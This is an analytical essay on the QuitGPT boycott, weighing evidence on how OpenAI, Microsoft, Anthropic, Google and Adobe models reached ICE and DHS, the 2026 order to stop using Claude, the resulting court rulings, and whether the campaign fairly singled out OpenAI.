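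The growth in storage is weak evidence of surveillance by itself, because it coincided with the hiring surge, and 12,000 new employees would produce a lot of ordinary email and paperwork. The image and video tools are stronger evidence, since an office that only needed to store files would have little use for them, but the reports don't establish what ICE was searching for.

Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, answered, telling Reuters on 18 February that it provided ICE with cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools and did not think the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Singh, 2026). It also said it supplied DHS and ICE "through partners", which is probably how GPT-4 reached the résumé tool.

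Some of the evidence about Microsoft is also evidence about OpenAI. The DHS list of commercial products includes Microsoft Copilot Chat, for writing first drafts and summarising long reports. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so DHS staff who used it were probably using OpenAI's technology, although the coverage doesn't identify the model. QuitGPT cited only the résumé tool, but Copilot may have given far more DHS employees access to OpenAI's models, for more routine work.

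### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the crackdown in public, while OpenAI's Sam Altman did so in a message to staff. On 26 January, two days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, Amodei posted about "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amodei, Hoffman Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026). He expressed similar concern on NBC News that night. Storyboard18's *Anthropic and OpenAI chiefs criticise ICE actions, express support for Trump* (2026) reported that both men also expressed confidence in Trump.

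According to TrustMeBro, a poor source that rewrites other outlets' stories, Amodei also told NBC that Anthropic had no contracts with ICE. Even if this account is right, it doesn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, which has no known contract with ICE either. ICE apparently got access to GPT-4 without a contract with OpenAI, and it could get access to Claude without one with Anthropic.

Elsewhere in DHS, the Secret Service used Claude to write code, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude*. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. It named DHS among the agencies that might have to remove Anthropic's tools but didn't identify the relevant entry in DHS's inventory. Anthropic had also been a partner in DHS's 2024 trials, so the model that ICE's investigators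 were to test could have been Claude.

Palantir is the most plausible route from Anthropic to ICE. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has contracts with Palantir, which works directly with the agency. Palantir offers Claude on its AI platform, and officials who monitored the US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January had Claude on their screens through it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. The inventory doesn't name the makers of the models in Palantir's tip-processing and address-finding tools, so it is unknown whether ICE also gets Claude through Palantir. Albergotti reports that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a Palantir application, so even a confirmed link would involve only one part of a larger system.

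There is some reason to think Anthropic would have objected. In September 2025, Semafor reported that the company had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception to its rules for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The Decoder wrote that the policy restricted use by the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. This refusal is the most relevant of these companies' known actions to the résumé tool, since ICE probably got GPT-4 through a contractor.

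But Anthropic's rule might not have stopped the résumé tool, which didn't surveil anyone. The policy also didn't define "domestic surveillance". If the rule protects only citizens in practice, it leaves out most of the people ICE is trying to deport. Some of the wording in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon leaves them out too.

### The order to stop using Claude

Anthropic's position in government changed abruptly a month after the inventory came out. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company was not refusing military work in general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes Claude as "extensively deployed" across the department and other national security agencies.

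On 27 February Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately but the Pentagon had six months. Some civilian agencies read the order more loosely, and NASA told FedScoop it would meet a six-month deadline. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to hostile states.

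Within days, the State, Treasury and Health departments moved to drop Claude and joined the Pentagon in switching to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Satter and Rozen of Reuters. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers switched to coding tools from OpenAI and Google. The Secret Service also removed Claude, and its chief information officer said this was easy because the application could run on other models. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its plans for the rest of the department.

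The order therefore coincided with the boycott's largest wave of publicity, when people were leaving ChatGPT for Claude while agencies were moving from Claude to ChatGPT. The order made it less likely that ICE was using Claude that spring, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had refused to serve ICE, because the dispute was about military terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The National Security Agency's use of Mythos, another Anthropic model, counted against the government. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order permanently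 blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged, including the instruction that agencies cut ties, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second case concerned a designation under a different law. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work.

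Civilian agencies had already begun to buy Claude again. Alder (2026) reports in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that the Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, before Lin ruled, and that the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it. *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (Alder, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public sector said in early September that the government version was open to any agency that needed the stricter level of federal security approval. ICE could presumably buy it. There is no record that it has, but in September ICE told Wilkinson that it was still deciding which models its planned AI assistant would use.

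### The companies compared

"Not found" in the table means the records and press coverage described above, the latest from late September 2026, contain no such evidence. Any of the five companies could have undisclosed business with ICE.

| Company | Named in DHS's AI disclosures | Contract with ICE or DHS | Indirect supply to ICE or DHS | Company's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, at ICE (inventory, January 2026) | Not found | Probable, through a contractor (inventory, January 2026) | On the résumé tool: not found |
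| Google | Veo 3 and Flow, at DHS (product list, January 2026) | With ICE: not found. Cloud role at CBP (contract documents, April 2025) | Not found for ICE | Denied border enforcement work (remarks to staff, October 2020) |
| Adobe | Firefly, at DHS (product list, January 2026) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Microsoft | Copilot Chat, at DHS (product list, January 2026); Azure translation tool, at ICE (inventory, mid-2026) | Azure awards at ICE (purchasing records, September 2025) | "Through partners" (company statement, February 2026) | Did not think ICE used its technology for mass surveillance (February 2026) |
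| Anthropic | DHS entry, details not found (press review, March 2026) | With ICE: not found. Secret Service used Claude (official's account, March 2026) | Possible through Palantir; use at ICE not found | No contracts with ICE (television interview, January 2026, reported second-hand) |

If the complaint is strictly about ICE, DHS and CBP records count for less than ICE records. By that test, OpenAI looks worse than Google, Adobe or Anthropic, because it is the only one of the four whose model ICE itself named. Microsoft looks worse than OpenAI, because ICE kept its data with Microsoft, paid for the service and was still using it after retiring the résumé tool.

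### Whether the campaign singled out OpenAI

One complaint about QuitGPT is that it held OpenAI to a standard it did not apply to the companies it recommended. Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* (2026) raised this about the Pentagon deal, noting that Google had removed an explicit ban on AI for surveillance and weapons from its rules the year before. The complaint is at least as strong on immigration, because DHS disclosed its use of Google's video generator on the same day as its use of GPT-4, and QuitGPT was still suggesting Gemini nearly three weeks later.

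The organisers anticipated this objection on their website, which included the question "Aren't all the AI companies bad? Why ChatGPT?" Their answer began with the Brockman and Altman donations. This is a good reply, and the records on Google's and Anthropic's government work don't weaken it. It would hold even if ICE had never used GPT-4, and the organisers' demand for ending the boycott was also about donations.

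The résumé tool, which came next in the same answer, does much less to set OpenAI apart. On present evidence, it can justify boycotting OpenAI rather than Anthropic. It can justify boycotting OpenAI rather than Google only for someone who thinks that sorting ICE's job applicants is worse than making the Department of Homeland Security's videos or connecting the Border Patrol's cameras, and the campaign never argued that.

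Rutger Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, which is a practical defence of choosing a single target. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he cited the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, and contrasted them with giving up Amazon, which he thought many Americans would find as hard as giving up oxygen. If he is right, a campaign needs a target that has done something objectionable and that people can give up, even if it isn't the worst offender. Microsoft would have been a fairer target on ICE, but a consumer boycott of it would have had little chance of success, since many people use its software because their employer does.

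That argument doesn't depend on the ICE claim either, but it does depend on the boycott's purpose. If the aim is to punish large donations to Trump, it hardly matters that the money moves to Google. But QuitGPT also wanted to send a signal to "ICE enablers", and that signal is confused if the campaign moves customers from one DHS supplier to another.

The organisers partly answered this by listing the smaller services first and writing that larger companies were doing "much more to enable authoritarianism" than smaller ones and open-source models. The reporting on DHS's lists does not connect Confer, Alpine or Lumo to the department, and a reader who followed the organisers' list in order would have avoided Google altogether. The preference for small companies rests on a general view of corporate power, so it does not depend on the résumé tool either.

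Open source is a less reliable guide to avoiding tools ICE might use than the campaign implied. Anyone, including ICE and its contractors, may run an open model on their own machines, and the developer can't see or stop them. A user who chooses an open model does avoid paying a company that could have refused to serve ICE.
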